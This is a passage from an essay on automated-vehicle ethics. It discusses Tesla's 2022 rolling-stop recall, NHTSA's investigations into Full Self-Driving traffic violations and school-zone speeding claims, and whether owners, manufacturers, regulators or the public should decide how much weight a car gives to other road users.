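His strongest argument for the method is that it makes designers accountable. Because the designer has to state an angle, a regulator can ask why she chose it and test whether the car behaves accordingly. A regulator has little to certify when a car's consideration for others is an accident of its training data. But a single angle won't give a cyclist more protection than a lorry unless the designer writes that into the measure of how the car affects nearby road users.

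### A common habit as a safety defect

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle defects, which can include how an automated system drives. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars with the test version of its Full Self-Driving system because they could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) that it submitted to NHTSA.

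Tesla had programmed the cars to make these "rolling stops", rather than a neural network having cloned the habit from drivers. The user had to enable the function in the settings, and it worked only at an all-way stop, below 5.6 mph and with good visibility. It also required that the car detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and that every road leading into it have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise the car stopped fully.

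These conditions were probably stricter than those many drivers apply when rolling through a stop sign. Tesla knew of no collision, injury or death linked to the function. It voluntarily decided on the recall after two meetings with NHTSA that month, and disabled the function with a software update. The official reason was that entering the junction without a full stop "may increase the risk of collision".

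In the recall, a regulator treated something that human drivers commonly do as a defect when a car did it. A full stop may protect someone even when the car has detected nobody, despite the objection that stopping at an empty junction wastes time and protects nobody. A child behind a parked van would not have counted as a relevant pedestrian until the cameras detected her, and a full stop gives them more time to do so. The stop partly guards against the car's own mistakes, which differ from those of the drivers who roll through.

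Tesla could remove the function by switching it off, which would not have been possible with a cloned habit.

### The investigation into traffic violations

NHTSA opened a much larger inquiry on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2.88 million Teslas. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the reports involve cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes.

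In six of the reported crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped fully at the light before driving on. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, according to NHTSA.

NHTSA is mainly investigating whether the driver supervising the system gets enough warning and time to react when the car makes an unexpected move, because the system requires an attentive human driver, who remains legally responsible for obeying traffic law.

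By 3 December 2025, the number of complaints had risen to 62, and there were also four media reports and 14 of the crash-related reports that companies must file. NHTSA gives these figures in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter in which it asks Tesla for a timeline of every crash, including what the system perceived, whether that was correct, and what the system planned to do.

The traffic-violation investigation appears to have still been preliminary a year after it opened. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a different investigation, into how the system copes with poor visibility, and Electrek reported then that the two were running separately. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to mid-October 2026 and lists no upgrade or closure of the traffic-violation investigation, and no recall resulting from it.

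Tesla's training method makes imitation a possible cause of these violations, but neither NHTSA document identifies it as one. A car might run a red light because it misread the signal, mistook another lane's green light for its own, or learned the wrong lesson from drivers who behaved well. Tesla's answers about what the system perceived could help to separate these explanations. Without such evidence, the incidents show that the system sometimes breaks the law, but not why.

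The same caution applies to a newer complaint. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and counts four incidents, none of them a crash. A petition is only a request for an investigation, and NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to grant this one, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

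### Who should set the weights

The owner has a claim to a say in how the car drives because she pays for it and rides in it. With a supervised system she also answers for its driving, and it seems unfair to hold her responsible for trade-offs she can't change. Tesla already gives owners some control over these trade-offs through speed profiles.

According to the release notes for version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the car can now slow down when it detects a speed camera. The driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. If she cancels twice at the same camera, the car no longer slows down there.

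That feature also shows why the owner's claim is weak. She avoids a fine by slowing for a camera and saves time by cancelling the slowdown. If the camera is there because people cross the road at that point, they bear some of the risk of her choice without having been asked. In the squeeze example, an owner who is free to set the weight below 0.75 can delay other people by 8 seconds to save herself 6.

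Manufacturers know things that owners and officials usually don't, such as how often the cameras miss a pedestrian at dusk. The conditions for the rolling stop would have been hard to write without Tesla's knowledge of its sensors. Manufacturers can also make every car of a model drive the same way, which would make it easier for other people to learn what to expect. But they earn their money from the people inside the car. If giving full weight to other people's time makes a company's cars slower and buyers notice, it may lose sales to a company that gives less.

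A regulator can remove that pressure by setting the same minimum for every company, and it can act for people who will never buy the car. It can also demand records that no pedestrian could obtain. But regulators tend to be slow. Tesla released the rolling stop in October 2020 and decided to withdraw it 15 months later. Regulation also works best when the behaviour is easy to define. A rule that cars must stop fully is easy to check, but a rule against making the drivers behind brake for a small benefit requires somebody to decide what counts as small.

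The public has the strongest claim to decide how much weight road users owe each other, because this is not an engineering question and everyone who uses the streets bears the consequences, including those too young to drive. Legislatures already make such decisions when they set speed limits, and a city could ask its residents how long cars should wait at crossings. A public vote has its own bias, since drivers may outnumber cyclists and put their own time first. People might also endorse equal weight for everyone in a survey but then buy a car that pushes into small gaps in traffic.

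These claims conflict less if each party decides something different. Owners could choose how briskly the car takes an empty bend, since the passengers bear most of the discomfort. Public bodies could set a minimum weight for other people's time and firm rules for their safety, and the manufacturer could build a car that meets them and publish the tests. With a minimum weight of 0.8, the squeeze would be worth 6 − 6.4 = −0.4, so a car that maximised this value would wait behind the gap whoever owned it. Owners who wanted to be more considerate could still raise the weight.
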